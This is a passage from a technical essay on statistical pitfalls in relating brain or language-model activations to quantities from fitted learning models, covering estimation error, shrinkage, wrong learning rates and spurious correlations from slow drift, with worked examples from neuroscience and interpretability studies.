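Estimation errors can distort comparisons between correlations that have different targets. Pan and colleagues computed uncertainty from exact counts but used an outside network to estimate empowerment, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the gap between the correlations of 0.73 for uncertainty and 0.55 for empowerment. Such errors wouldn't by themselves change the layer in which each correlation peaks.

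Value and prediction error can also differ in reliability, even though one is computed from the other. Suppose rewards of 0 and 1 are equally likely, giving them a variance of 0.25, and the true values and the errors in estimating them each have a variance of 0.02. The reliability of estimated value is then 0.5. The estimated prediction error, δ = r − V, contains the same estimation error, but also the reward, which is known exactly. If reward and value are uncorrelated, the true prediction errors have a variance of 0.27, and their estimates have a reliability of 0.27/0.29, or 0.93. If a layer's activity had a correlation of 0.8 with both true quantities, its measured correlation would be 0.57 with estimated value and 0.77 with estimated prediction error.

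### Posterior means and Berkson error

So far the estimates have been more spread out than the truth. Bayesian estimates are usually less spread out. A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a distribution of plausible values before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to give a posterior distribution. Researchers often use the mean of this posterior as their estimate. If x and its errors are normally distributed and the prior has the right mean m and variance, the posterior mean is

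x* = λ · (raw estimate) + (1 − λ) · m

With m = 0 and a reliability of 0.5, a raw utility of 2 becomes 1. The noisier the data, the closer the estimate moves to m.

This changes the error. The true quantity now equals the estimate plus something unpredictable,

x = x* + e

where e is unrelated to x* and not to x. This is Berkson error. Substituting it into s = bx + noise gives s = bx* + (be + noise), and since the part in brackets is unrelated to x*, the regression recovers the slope b without bias. A probe trained on posterior means has the opposite problem: its targets are compressed, so its weights shrink by λ.

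| | Classical error | Berkson error from posterior means |
|---|---|---|
| Slope when activations are regressed on the estimate | Shrinks by λ | Unbiased |
| Slope when a probe predicts the estimate | Unbiased | Shrinks by λ |
| Correlation | Shrinks by √λ | Shrinks by √λ |
| Highest possible R² for a probe | λ | λ |

When all items are equally reliable, posterior means are the raw estimates on a compressed scale, so the correlation is the same in both columns. If some items have far fewer comparisons than others, the Bayesian fit shrinks their estimates more strongly toward the prior mean, and the correlation can improve.

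Berkson error can also arise without a Bayesian fit. Suppose a network's expected reward on each trial equals the cognitive model's prediction plus random variation unrelated to that prediction. Regressing activations on the prediction then gives the right slope but a lower correlation. A wrong learning rate causes neither classical nor Berkson error, because it distorts the whole series systematically.

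### How shrunken estimates can exaggerate an effect

*On the importance of avoiding shortcuts in applying cognitive models* (Boehm, Marsman and colleagues, 2018) shows that when first-stage estimates come from a hierarchical model, their errors can create or exaggerate effects as well as hide them. Researchers therefore can't assume that a positive result is conservative.

A hierarchical model fits all the agents in a group together and learns the prior from them. In the simplest version, each agent has a true mean drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ², and contributes K trials that scatter around its own mean with variance σ². An agent's average over K trials then has an error variance of σ²/K, so its reliability is

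λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²/K)

The model pulls each agent's average towards μ, which gives the best estimates for individual agents. But the variance between the pulled-in estimates is λ²(τ² + σ²/K) = λτ², which is smaller than the true variance τ². (Boehm and colleagues argue this point from the posterior variance of a single agent, which is τ²(1 − λ). That is a different quantity, but their conclusion stands.)

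The trouble begins when a researcher takes these estimates into an ordinary t test to compare two groups of N agents. The test divides the difference between the group means by

√[(v₁ + v₂)/N]

where v₁ and v₂ are the variances of the estimates within each group. For raw averages, each variance is τ² + σ²/K, or τ²/λ. Suppose the hierarchical model pulls every agent towards the mean of its own group. The difference between the groups stays the same, but each variance falls to λτ². The denominator is then too small by a factor of λ, and t is too large by a factor of 1/λ. At a reliability of 0.5, t doubles, and a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gives one about a third of the time.

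Boehm and colleagues measured this in simulated response-time experiments with 2 to 30 people per group and 2 to 30 trials per person. They simulated 200 data sets for each of 64 combinations of settings and found false-positive rates of up to six times the nominal 5%. The rates were highest with many people and few trials each, where the pull towards the group mean is strongest. In most other conditions, the two-step test behaved much like a test on the true means. Two trials per person is extreme, but the simulated model is also unusually easy to fit, and they warn that more complex models may be affected even at much larger sample sizes.

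They also tested the opposite shortcut, in which the researcher skips the hierarchical model and compares the raw averages. This underestimates the standardised effect size by a factor of √λ and loses statistical power, but it is the safer mistake because its false-positive rate stayed close to 5%. It is also common in psychology. Of the 93 suitable papers that Boehm and colleagues checked in one journal, 74 analysed participants' averages.

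Treating estimates as observations could mislead anyone who estimates learning rates for many models with a hierarchical fit and then tests whether two families of models differ. It could also distort a measure of how well a probe works. Suppose true utilities have a variance of 1 between topics and 1 within topics, and the raw estimates have an error variance of 1. A probe that knows only the topic of each item explains half of the variance in the true utilities and a third of the variance in the raw estimates. If a hierarchical model first pulls each utility towards the average for its topic, the variance within topics falls to 0.5, and the same probe explains two thirds. Gilg and colleagues avoided this by using maximum likelihood, which doesn't pull estimates towards a group mean, and by testing the probe on topics it hadn't seen.

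### Standard errors for a generated regressor

Economists met the two-stage problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to relate outcomes such as output to people's expectations. Nobody had recorded the expectations, so researchers predicted them with a first regression and used the predictions in a second. Pagan (1984), in *Econometric Issues in the Analysis of Regressions with Generated Regressors*, worked out the consequences. Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos (2003), in *A Modified Least Squares Estimator in Estimating Generated Regressor Models*, set out the model as

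y = αz̄ + Xβ + u, with z = z̄ + v and z̄ = Zγ

Here z̄ is the expectation, z is the actual outcome, and Z holds the information people used to form the expectation. (α is an ordinary slope, not a learning rate.) The researcher estimates γ by regressing z on Z, computes ẑ = Zγ̂, and uses ẑ in place of z̄. Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos report that Pagan showed that the estimated slope converges to the true one as the sample grows, but that the usual standard errors are wrong.

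In the economists' case, the slope is not attenuated in large samples because the errors in ẑ all come from a few parameters, and more data makes the estimates of those parameters more precise. With fitted utilities, however, each new outcome brings its own error, so adding outcomes without adding comparisons per outcome does not change λ. A series of learned values resembles the economists' case, since every error in it comes from the same estimate of the learning rate.

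To see what happens to the standard error, write V(t) for the value computed with the true learning rate α and V′(t) for the amount by which it changes per unit change in α. With a slightly wrong estimate α̂, the researcher uses approximately V(t) + (α̂ − α)V′(t). Regressing the activation on this gives

b̂ ≈ b + (ordinary sampling error) − b·c·(α̂ − α), where c = cov(V, V′)/var(V)

If the errors in the two stages are independent, the variance of the estimated slope is

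var(b̂) ≈ (usual variance) + b²c²·var(α̂)

Standard software reports only the first term, which it calculates from how much the activations scatter around the fitted line. The error in α̂ affects all trials together, so it changes the line's slope but hardly adds to the scatter.

The second term can be large. For an option that pays out independently with a constant probability, the variance of V is proportional to α/(2 − α), so c = 1/[α(2 − α)], which is 2.8 at α = 0.2. With b = 1, a usual standard error of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.05 for α̂, the second term adds 0.14² to the variance. The correct standard error is then 0.17, and a nominal 95% interval based on the usual standard error contains the true slope about 75% of the time.

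Running more trials doesn't solve this, because doubling the length of the experiment halves both terms and leaves the usual standard error too small by the same proportion. Murphy and Topel (1985), in *Estimation and Inference in Two-Step Econometric Models*, describe the resulting hypothesis tests as biased even in large samples. They derived a general formula for correct standard errors, which had a major effect on the tests in two examples from the economic literature of the time. Fitting several agents separately and testing their average slope also helps. The slopes then differ partly because of errors in α̂, so the spread between agents includes the missing term.

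*Two-step estimation in linear regressions with adaptive learning* (Mayer, 2022) studies an economic model that is especially close to reinforcement learning. People in the model hold an expectation a(t) and correct it by a fraction θ/t of each prediction error, which is the update rule for V with a learning rate that declines over time. The researcher estimates θ from a noisy survey of expectations, then regresses outcomes on the expectation computed from that estimate. Mayer proves that estimating θ multiplies the variance of the second-stage slope by 1 + B, where B depends on θ, the slope β and the ratio of the survey's error variance to the noise variance of the outcomes.

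In that model the inflation can be very small. With θ = 3 and β = 0.5, Mayer's formula gives a B of about 0.016 times the ratio, so the inflation would be noticeable only if the survey were far noisier than the outcomes. In the earlier example with a constant learning rate, B is 1.9. Researchers who fit a learning rate therefore need to calculate the correction rather than assume it is serious or negligible.

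The estimated slope is also biased in small samples, and not always towards zero. Mitsopoulos and Magdalinos simulated their model 10,000 times for each of 20 combinations of sample size and true slope. With 15 observations, the estimates averaged 9.37 for a true slope of 10, −4.58 for a true slope of −5, and almost exactly 1.1 for a true slope of 1.1. With 200 observations, the first two averages were 9.96 and −4.97.

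The slope of 1.1 escaped because the errors in the two stages were correlated in these simulations. If the error u in the regressor is related to the noise in the outcome, the attenuation formula becomes

b* = λb + (1 − λ) · cov(u, noise)/var(u)

so the estimate moves towards the ratio on the right instead of towards zero. In the simulations that ratio was 135/125, or 1.08. Something similar could happen in a language model if researchers record activations in the same runs that supply the choices, because a quirk in the wording of a prompt can shift both.

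Anyone repeating the study by Demircan and colleagues with a fitted learning rate, instead of one set by hand, would need to correct the slope's standard error before computing its confidence interval.

### When a test of zero is still valid

The extra variance b²c²·var(α̂) disappears when b = 0, because errors in the estimated value don't matter if the activation has no relation to value. The usual standard error is then correct, so a researcher can test the hypothesis of exactly zero slope in the ordinary way, even though a confidence interval around a non-zero slope would be too narrow. Mayer obtains the same result for the learning model, where B is zero when β is zero, and credits Pagan with the version for ordinary regression.

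*Large Sample Estimation and Hypothesis Testing*, a handbook chapter by Newey and McFadden, shows more generally that a first step has no effect on the variance of the second if the second would converge on the right answer even when the first converges on a wrong one. This condition holds when the true slope is zero. An activation unrelated to the whole history of choices and rewards has zero slope on values computed with any learning rate. Classical error also leaves the slope at zero, since λ × 0 = 0.

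This is reassuring for studies that only test whether some relation exists, provided that they also deal with drifting series and searches over many features, which can invalidate a test for other reasons. But the test addresses only the hypothesis of no relation. It may well reject that hypothesis for an activation that tracks only the last reward, and not value, because the last reward is part of the history from which value is computed.

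The guarantee also fails when the regression contains a second inferred quantity with a real effect. Suppose an activation s follows x₁ with a slope of 1, and x₂ has no effect on it. Both quantities have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The researcher knows x₂ exactly but has only an estimate of x₁, with a reliability of 0.5. The estimate accounts for only part of the effect of x₁, and because x₁ and x₂ are correlated, the fitted slope for x₂ includes some of the rest. In a large sample, the fitted slopes are 0.39 for x₁ and 0.37 for x₂, so the activation appears to track both about equally. Collecting more items at the same reliability shrinks the standard errors but doesn't correct the slopes.

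## How much does a wrong learning rate or other parameter matter?

Neuroscientists have disagreed about how much a wrong learning rate harms a two-stage analysis. Wilson and Niv argued in 2015 that the analysis can still find a learning signal in the brain when the learning rate is badly wrong. Katahira and Toyama replied in 2021 that an error too small to hide a signal can still make two groups appear to differ when their brains respond identically. Both results follow from the same formulas and apply to language models.

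### Why a wrong learning rate rarely hides a signal

Suppose an activation follows the true series with slope b, plus noise with standard deviation σ, but the researcher has only a series computed with the wrong parameter. Wilson and Niv standardise both series, which means that they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. In a long experiment the estimated slope is then

b̂ = ρb

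where ρ is the correlation between the true series and the fitted one. The correlation between the activation and the fitted series shrinks by the same factor. With ρ = 0.9, the effect looks 10% smaller than it is.

Whether the researcher still detects the effect depends on the t statistic:

t = ρ·C·√(T − 2) / √[1 + C²(1 − ρ²)]

Here T is the number of trials and C = b/σ is the contrast-to-noise ratio, the strength of the signal relative to the noise. A wrong parameter lowers t by shrinking the slope and by leaving part of the signal unexplained, which counts as noise in the denominator.

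For the learning rate, Wilson and Niv worked out ρ exactly. They assumed a fixed distribution of rewards, with each reward independent of the last, and an experiment long enough for the starting values not to matter. With a true learning rate α and a fitted rate α̂, the correlation between the two series of values is

ρ = √[αα̂(2 − α)(2 − α̂)] / (α + α̂ − αα̂)

and the correlation between the two series of prediction errors is

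ρ = (α + α̂)·√[(2 − α)(2 − α̂)] / [2(α + α̂ − αα̂)]

Suppose the true learning rate is 0.1 and the researcher uses 0.5. Then ρ is √(0.05 × 2.85)/0.55 = 0.69 for value and 0.6 × √2.85/1.1 = 0.92 for prediction error. With 50 trials and C = 1, which Wilson and Niv consider fairly typical of brain imaging, using the wrong rate lowers t from 6.9 to 5.9 for prediction error and to 3.8 for value. Both are still significant at p < 0.001.

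A wrong learning rate affects prediction errors less than values because prediction errors contain the reward, which doesn't depend on the learning rate. At a rate close to 0, the expected reward hardly moves, so the prediction error is roughly the reward minus a constant. At a rate of 1, the agent expects the previous reward, so the prediction error is the current reward minus the previous one. Half of the variance of that difference comes from the current reward, so the two series correlate at 1/√2, or about 0.71. No other pair of learning rates gives a lower correlation. Values have no such minimum, and their ρ falls towards 0 as one of the rates does. The reward's presence in prediction errors also creates a problem, because an activation that simply follows reward will correlate with prediction error too.

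The floor also holds only if rewards vary independently, and in the two-step game of Demircan and colleagues, the same actions always earn the same points. If an agent picks an option 30 times, starting from a value of zero, and always earns the same points, the prediction error shrinks by a factor of 1 − α each time. The value is a constant minus that error, so both have the same ρ. This ρ is 0.73 for a rate of 0.1 fitted as 0.5, and only 0.31 for a rate near 0 fitted as 1. The series in the game combine several options and average over four transitions, so their ρ will differ. A researcher can find it by running the cognitive model on the recorded choices at several learning rates and correlating the results.

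### The test on real brain scans

Wilson and Niv reanalysed two published experiments, using every learning rate from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The first test used data from 16 people whom Niv and colleagues had scanned for a 2012 paper. One stimulus paid nothing or 40 cents with equal probability. In the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, the slopes for value and prediction error hardly changed with the learning rate. For most people, the log likelihoods of the scans at the best and worst rates differed by less than 2, which is very weak evidence for one rate over the other. The signal was also weak, with C at about 0.4.

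The other data came from an experiment that Daw and colleagues published in 2006, in which 16 people made 300 choices each among four options whose average payoffs drifted. Wilson and Niv looked at a region of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, where C was about 11. Here the slope for value depended little on the learning rate and the slope for prediction error depended on it strongly. (One sentence in their paper swaps the two, but the rest of it agrees on this order.)

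Their formula for drifting rewards predicts the reversal. If the average payoff drifts far and slowly, expected rewards follow the same drift at almost any learning rate. Prediction errors are the actual rewards minus the expected ones, so a slow learner's errors include how far its expectations lag behind the drift. The table gives ρ for a true rate of 0.1 fitted as 0.5, with drift settings close to those of the experiment.

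| Rewards | ρ for value | ρ for prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, from a fixed distribution | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Always the same, 30 choices | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Drifting average | 0.94 | 0.75 |

With drifting rewards, 0.71 is no longer the minimum correlation between prediction-error series. At these settings, the series for a learning rate near 0 and the series for a learning rate of 1 have a correlation of about 0.22.

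With the same scans, the assumed learning rate could also have determined whether a researcher reported a prediction error signal or a value signal in the region. Prediction error was significant at low rates and value at high ones, because each resembles the payoff in that range. Wilson and Niv call this worrying, and I think mislabelling a signal is a bigger problem for interpretability than missing one.

 

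The signal in this region was strong enough for Wilson and Niv to estimate the learning rate from the scans themselves. Their estimates averaged 0.36, with a standard error of 0.08.

### How a shared learning rate creates a false difference

Many psychiatric studies use one learning rate for all participants because estimates for individuals are noisy. Katahira and Toyama simulated the effect of this when patients learn more slowly than healthy volunteers, as some studies of depression have found. They gave 20 simulated patients a learning rate of 0.2 and 20 controls a rate of 0.4. Everyone received the same 100 outcomes, 40 of them rewards, and every brain signal followed the prediction error with a slope of 1. They then computed the prediction errors for both groups with a learning rate of 0.3.

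The estimated slopes differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.039). The effect size d (the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within groups) was 0.68. A researcher would have concluded that the patients' brains respond less to prediction errors.

By the measure in the previous formulas, the learning rate was almost perfect. The fitted prediction errors correlate with the true ones at more than 0.99 in both groups. The trouble is their scale. When rewards are independent, the variance of the prediction errors is 2/(2 − α) times the variance of the rewards, so they vary more at higher learning rates. Katahira and Toyama kept the series in their original units, where the estimated slope is

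b̂ = ρb × (standard deviation of the true series) / (standard deviation of the fitted series)

This gives a slope of 0.97 for the slow learners and 1.03 for the fast ones. The gap is only 0.06, but the slopes within each group have a standard deviation of 0.094, so the expected d is 0.64. A study of this size would find a significant difference about half the time.

The false difference is much larger if reward and value are separate regressors. Researchers separate them to check that a signal follows both parts of the prediction error, r − V, and not only the reward. The reward is known exactly, so all the error is in value. The expected slopes for value are 0.77 and 1.17, and in the simulated sample d was 1.96. The slopes for reward didn't differ significantly.

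Running more trials makes the problem worse, because the two slopes settle at 0.97 and 1.03 instead of 1 while the noise around them shrinks, so d grows with the square root of the number of trials. A researcher also can't justify a shared rate by showing that the fitted learning rates don't differ significantly, because noisy estimates can hide a real difference. The size of the false effect depends on the task, and with drifting rewards the effect can shrink or change direction.

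It's harder to say how many published findings this explains. Katahira and Toyama point to a 2018 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found weaker responses to reward prediction errors in people with depression. The difference was about the same size when Kumar and colleagues fitted each person's learning rate separately, so a shared rate can't fully explain it.

### Why standardising doesn't solve the problem

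The false difference is mostly one of scale, but standardising every series to remove it can create other false differences, even when every learning rate is right, as Schaaf, Miletić and colleagues (2025) show in *Interpretation of individual differences in computational neuroscience using a latent input approach*. Dividing a series by its standard deviation multiplies its slope by that standard deviation, which depends on the learning rate. With independent rewards, the standard deviation of the prediction errors is 14% higher at a learning rate of 0.5 than at 0.05, and that of the values is 3.6 times as high. Two agents with these learning rates and identical responses to value would therefore have standardised slopes that differ by a factor of 3.6.

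Schaaf and colleagues recommend leaving the series in their original units and fitting the learning rates separately. Standardising did no harm in Wilson and Niv's work, because the choice of units doesn't affect a test of whether one agent's slope is zero.

Another parameter can change the scale of the prediction errors without a detectable effect on choices. Suppose an agent experiences each reward as κ times its stated size, so that its prediction error is κr − V. Doubling κ doubles all the values and prediction errors, but halving β at the same time leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, as with utilities. Choice data therefore cannot distinguish these two agents, even though a signal that follows the prediction error is twice as large in one as in the other.

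Chase (2023), in *A novel technique for delineating the effect of variation*, simulated 5,000 people and found that the slope for prediction error depended far more on reward sensitivity than on the learning rate. Chase proposed adding a regressor for how fast the prediction error changes from trial to trial. The slope for this regressor follows the learning rate and is almost unrelated to reward sensitivity, but with realistic scanner noise its test–retest reliability was only 0.17 over blocks of 100 trials.

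### When the model lacks a process

Fitting each agent separately works only if the cognitive model has the right form. Katahira and Toyama tested this with forgetting, in which the value of the option the agent didn't choose drifts back towards a default μ:

V(t+1) = V(t) + φ[μ − V(t)]

A simulation compared two groups of 30 people with the same learning rate of 0.5 and the same neural response to prediction error. One group forgot quickly (φ = 0.4) and the other slowly (φ = 0.05). Each person made 180 choices between two options, one that paid out 80% of the time and one that paid out 20% of the time, and these rates swapped halfway through.

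Katahira and Toyama then fitted a model without forgetting to each person's choices. The quick forgetters appeared to respond less to prediction errors (d = 1.04), and when reward was entered separately, the difference for value reached d = 1.85. No learning rate could have prevented this, because the groups differed in forgetting, which the model left out. When they added forgetting to the model, the significant differences disappeared.

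In practice, it is hard to know what to add to the model. Comparing candidate models identifies only the best of them. Katahira and Toyama suggest training a recurrent neural network, which can learn almost any dependence on past choices and rewards, and checking whether its predictions show a pattern that the cognitive model misses.

Leaving a process out of the fitted model can also distort utilities. Suppose a language model picks whichever option comes first on 30% of questions and otherwise follows its utilities. Randomising the order stops this habit from favouring any particular outcome, but the habit still pulls every choice probability towards 50%. With β set to 1, true utility differences of 1, 2 and 4 become fitted differences of 0.67, 1.19 and 1.64. The fitted utilities keep the correct ranking but understate the differences, especially the large ones. If a persona or further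 training removed the habit, the fitted utilities would spread out even though the true utilities hadn't changed.

### Low noise and large samples

Researchers can record activations without measurement error and for as many trials as they can run. Both advantages make the results more sensitive to a wrong parameter. The table applies the t formula to prediction errors when the true learning rate is 0.1 but the fitted rate is 0.5. The last column shows how much higher the log likelihood of the activations is at the true rate than at the fitted rate, a difference of (T/2)·ln[1 + C²(1 − ρ²)].

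| C | Trials | t, right rate | t, wrong rate | Gap in log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 50 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 6,000 | 54 | 48 | 216 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 774 | 177 | 8,356 |

In the last two rows, the signal is easy to detect at either learning rate, but the gap in log likelihood, which is negligible in the first row, is very large. These figures are calculated as if trials were independent, which overstates the gap if the noise carries over from one trial to the next. Researchers could use this sensitivity to estimate the learning rate from the activations and compare it with the rate that best explains the choices.

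Activations can be read exactly, but C is still finite because the network's other computations act as noise. In the two-step game, the best feature that Demircan and colleagues found had a correlation of 0.58 with the prediction error. If their prediction-error series was correct, that implies a C of about 0.7, which is ordinary for a brain scan. Their data's advantage is the number of trials, with 6,000 choices in the original game alone.

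This precision can make a false difference between agents statistically significant. In the simulation by Katahira and Toyama, one agent has a learning rate of 0.2 and another has a rate of 0.4, but both are analysed at a shared rate of 0.3. The resulting false gap of 0.06 between their slopes is about half its standard error after 100 trials and 4.5 times its standard error after 10,000.

### Comparing networks, prompts and personas

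Fitted learning rates vary between language models and tasks. Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose between two options for 100 trials, with 200 runs in each condition. Average fitted learning rates ranged from 0.09 to 0.22 when both options paid out 25% of the time, and from 0.17 to 0.33 when one paid out 75% of the time. If a network's learning rate were 0.09 and a researcher used 0.33, ρ would be 0.79 for value and 0.96 for prediction error.

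These estimates may themselves come from an incomplete model. Wang and colleagues capped β at 5, and nearly all their estimates reached the cap. They interpret this as rigid choice, but also suggest testing whether a tendency to repeat choices would explain it. There is good reason to suspect it would. An option that pays out a quarter of the time has a value of around 0.25. With β = 5 and the other option valued at zero, the softmax rule gives a 22% chance of switching. At the least random setting, however, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses.

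Changing the prompt can change which model best fits the behaviour, as well as the model's parameters. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) compared models of play in a strategic game. With ordinary prompts, reinforcement learning described DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 best, though it generally failed to reproduce their behaviour. With a prompting method called SCoT, the best model for DeepSeek tracked the opponent's past moves, and the best model for GPT-4.1 also accounted for how the player's own moves influence the opponent. A researcher who searched the activations for the same prediction error under both prompts could find a weaker match under one of them simply because the model fits worse there.

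The same study found very little variation between agents that ran the same language model with the same prompt. This makes a false difference between groups look larger, because d divides the difference by the variation within groups.

The effect of a wrong learning rate also depends on what the researcher compares. Activations in different networks have no common unit, so comparing raw slopes between model sizes means little. Correlations avoid this problem and are less sensitive to small errors in the learning rate. If noise is low, a shared rate of 0.3 barely changes the correlations for prediction error when the true rates are 0.2 and 0.4. Large errors can still distort correlations, though. For example, suppose value correlates at 0.8 with the best feature at two checkpoints of a network, and training has raised the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5 between them. If rewards are independent,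 a researcher who used 0.1 for both checkpoints would find correlations of 0.8 and then 0.55, and might conclude that the network had partly lost its representation of value.

Utility models have no learning rate, and a network's tendency to pick the first option mostly changes the spread of the fitted utilities. This has little effect on the persona tests by Gilg and colleagues, which rely on correlations, or on the finding by Mazeika and colleagues that probe accuracy improves with model size, because they scored probes on which outcome a network prefers. It would be a bigger problem for both if the utility model described some personas or model sizes worse than others.

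Katahira and Toyama recommend reporting a comparison under several ways of fitting the model, including a shared learning rate, individual rates and a hierarchical fit. A hierarchical fit with one prior for everyone pulls all the learning rates towards the overall average, so it can produce a weaker form of the shared-rate error. Individual fits are more practical for networks than for patients, because a researcher can usually collect thousands more choices from a network. If a difference between two networks appears only with a shared rate, it is more likely to come from the fitted learning rates than from the activations.

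## Can slow drift, a wide search or reused data produce a match by chance?

An activation can match an unrelated fitted series even if every parameter of the cognitive model is right. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, showed that this happens easily in brain research. They simulated an agent that chose between two actions over about 174 trials, in four blocks with different reward probabilities. They fitted a learning rate and a choice sensitivity to its choices, computed the value of each action on every trial, and regressed the spike counts of simulated neurons on the two values. Under the usual rule in that literature, a neuron counts as a value neuron if its slope is significant for exactly one of the two values.

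In one group of neurons, the firing rate followed one of the values. The test identified 42% of these neurons and missed the rest, mostly because spike counts are noisy. In another group, the firing rate was a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount on each trial. These neurons had no connection to the agent or the task, but the test also identified 42% of them. If trials had been independent, it would have identified just under 10%.

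Real neurons gave similar results. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings of 89 neurons from a monkey's motor cortex and 39 from the auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats, all from unrelated experiments, and regressed their activity on the simulated agent's values. The test classified 36% of the motor neurons and 23% of the auditory neurons as value neurons. Several prominent studies had reported value signals in 10–40% of neurons in the striatum, so drift alone could produce figures in that range.

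### Why slow series agree so often

A t test compares a slope with the variation expected if trials were independent. These trials aren't independent, because learned values change little from one trial to the next, and the firing rates of many neurons also drift. If both happen to be high in the first half of a session and low in the second, that single coincidence can look like agreement across a hundred trials.

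Let φ₁ be the correlation between values on neighbouring trials, and φ₂ the same correlation for the activation. If both fade geometrically over longer gaps, then for a test of zero correlation, n trials are worth about

n* = n(1 − φ₁φ₂) / (1 + φ₁φ₂)

independent ones. When rewards are independent, φ₁ = 1 − α, so a learning rate of 0.1 gives 0.9. If φ₂ is also 0.9, then 1,000 trials are worth about 105. The t statistic is about three times too large, and a test at the 5% level gives a false positive roughly half the time. If either φ is zero, n* equals n, so the problem arises only when both series drift.

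Running more trials doesn't lower the false-positive rate. In the formula, n* grows in proportion to n, so the rate stays the same. For random walks, more trials raise the rate. Two unrelated walks of 10,000 steps correlate about as strongly as two walks of 200 steps, because a longer walk also wanders further, but the correlation needed for significance falls from 0.14 at 200 steps to 0.02 at 10,000. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks in their simulation, the share of false value neurons did not fall.

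*INTENSE* (2026) reports the same problem beyond learned values, in simulated calcium imaging data. Calcium imaging records neurons through slow changes in fluorescence. The slow dynamics of the neural and behavioural signals created spurious correlations that looked highly significant under ordinary tests.

### Comparing a neuron with other sessions

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein tested published corrections on neurons unrelated to the task. One earlier study had shuffled spike counts within each block, and another had added the spike counts from previous trials to the regression. Both methods still produced too many false matches.

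The proposed alternative is a permutation test. A neuron that follows the values in its own session should match them better than it matches values from sessions on other days. The test regresses each neuron on the values from every session and accepts the match only if the t statistic for its own session is among the most extreme 5%. About 10% of random-walk neurons passed, as expected with two tests at 5% each. The test also detected only 29% of the neurons that really did follow the values, down from 42% with the earlier test.

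They then reanalysed recordings of 214 neurons from the basal ganglia, the group of brain regions that includes the striatum, in rats that were learning from rewards. An ordinary regression at p < 0.01 classified 32% of the neurons as value neurons, and the permutation test classified 3.6%. Chance alone would give about 2%. They concluded that the claim that the striatum represents action values had yet to be properly tested.

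Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with a reanalysis of their own earlier recordings, which included 383 sessions with 27 rats. They began by measuring how often each method goes wrong. They simulated neurons with no relation to value, but with about as much correlation between neighbouring trials as the real ones, and paired them with the rats' real choices. An ordinary regression found value signals in more than 10% of these neurons, where 5% was the target. The permutation test across sessions came out at about 5%, and so did three other methods:

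- The pseudosession method compares the neuron with values from simulated sessions, which the researcher generates from the fitted learning model.
- Fourier phase randomisation scrambles the neural series but keeps the strength of every frequency, so the scrambled series drifts as slowly as the original but at different times.
- A variant of phase randomisation also keeps the original distribution of spike counts.

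These three methods found significant action-value signals in the real recordings from seven of the eight rat brain areas that Shin and colleagues examined, all except the dorsolateral striatum. The permutation test found somewhat fewer value neurons, but still more than expected by chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum.

Shin and colleagues think the permutation test is too strict for experiments like theirs. Every session used the same four pairs of reward probabilities in blocks of about 40 trials, and the better side switched at the start of each block. The values in any two sessions therefore tended to rise and fall together, or in opposite directions if the sessions had started with different better sides. A neuron that really encodes value also matches the values from other sessions quite well, so its match with its own session looks unremarkable. The pseudosession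 method has the same weakness because the simulated sessions copy the block structure.

The two groups also got different results when they added activity from previous trials to the regression. Shin and colleagues found that this reduced false positives to chance. A likely reason is the kind of drift they simulated. Their simulated firing rates kept 80% of any deviation from one trial to the next, so only about a tenth remained after ten trials, whereas a random walk keeps all of it. Their reanalysis is good evidence that value signals in these areas aren't all drift, but the percentages from ordinary regressions are still too high.

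### Drift in a language model's context

A language model's activations can change with a token's position and the amount of text before it, regardless of what the text says. In the two-step game of Demircan and colleagues, the prompt grows by one episode at a time, so later choices have longer contexts. The prediction error also shrinks over time as the learner's values approach the true payoffs. If an agent's value estimate starts at zero and it earns the same points on 30 picks in a row, its prediction error at a learning rate of 0.1 has a correlation of −0.93 with the pick number. A feature that only counted episodes could therefore look very much like a prediction-error feature.

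The real series is less smooth than this. Demircan and colleagues also found that their best feature jumped when the rewards or transitions changed partway through a run, which a count of episodes can't explain. Seeing the correlation for all runs with the effect of position removed would be more convincing still.

The uncertainty measure in the alchemy study by Pan and colleagues has a similar trend built in, because its formula includes the trial number T. For an element the player has never used, the measure rises from 1.52 on trial 10 to 2.49 on trial 500. Any feature that tracks the length of the context will therefore correlate with uncertainty to some extent. A partial correlation that holds T fixed would show how much of the reported correlation of 0.73 comes from this trend.

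Swapping runs, the counterpart of swapping sessions, would be a weak test of the two-step result. All the runs share one set of payoffs and one schedule, so their prediction errors should change in similar ways over time. A feature that accurately tracked the errors in its own run would also correlate with those in the other runs, and so could easily fail the test. We could therefore conclude little from a failure, though a pass would be strong evidence.

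Another common method is to shift one series in time against the other and see how often the shifted version matches equally well. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that small shifts leave a slowly changing series almost unchanged, and that a short series doesn't allow enough larger shifts. A run of 60 choices would have the same problem.

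Researchers who work with language models can avoid this problem more easily than neuroscientists because they can easily generate new runs. They could give each run different payoffs and change points, which would make swapping a fair test. With existing data, they could subtract the average across runs at each position from both the activation and the fitted series, then correlate what is left. This removes anything that depends on position alone, including any part of the real signal that all runs share. *Tests for partial correlation between repeatedly observed nonstationary nonlinear timeseries* (2021) describes a similar formal test that uses repeated runs to check a correlation while controlling for other variables. The test works even when the agent's own choices produce the predictors.

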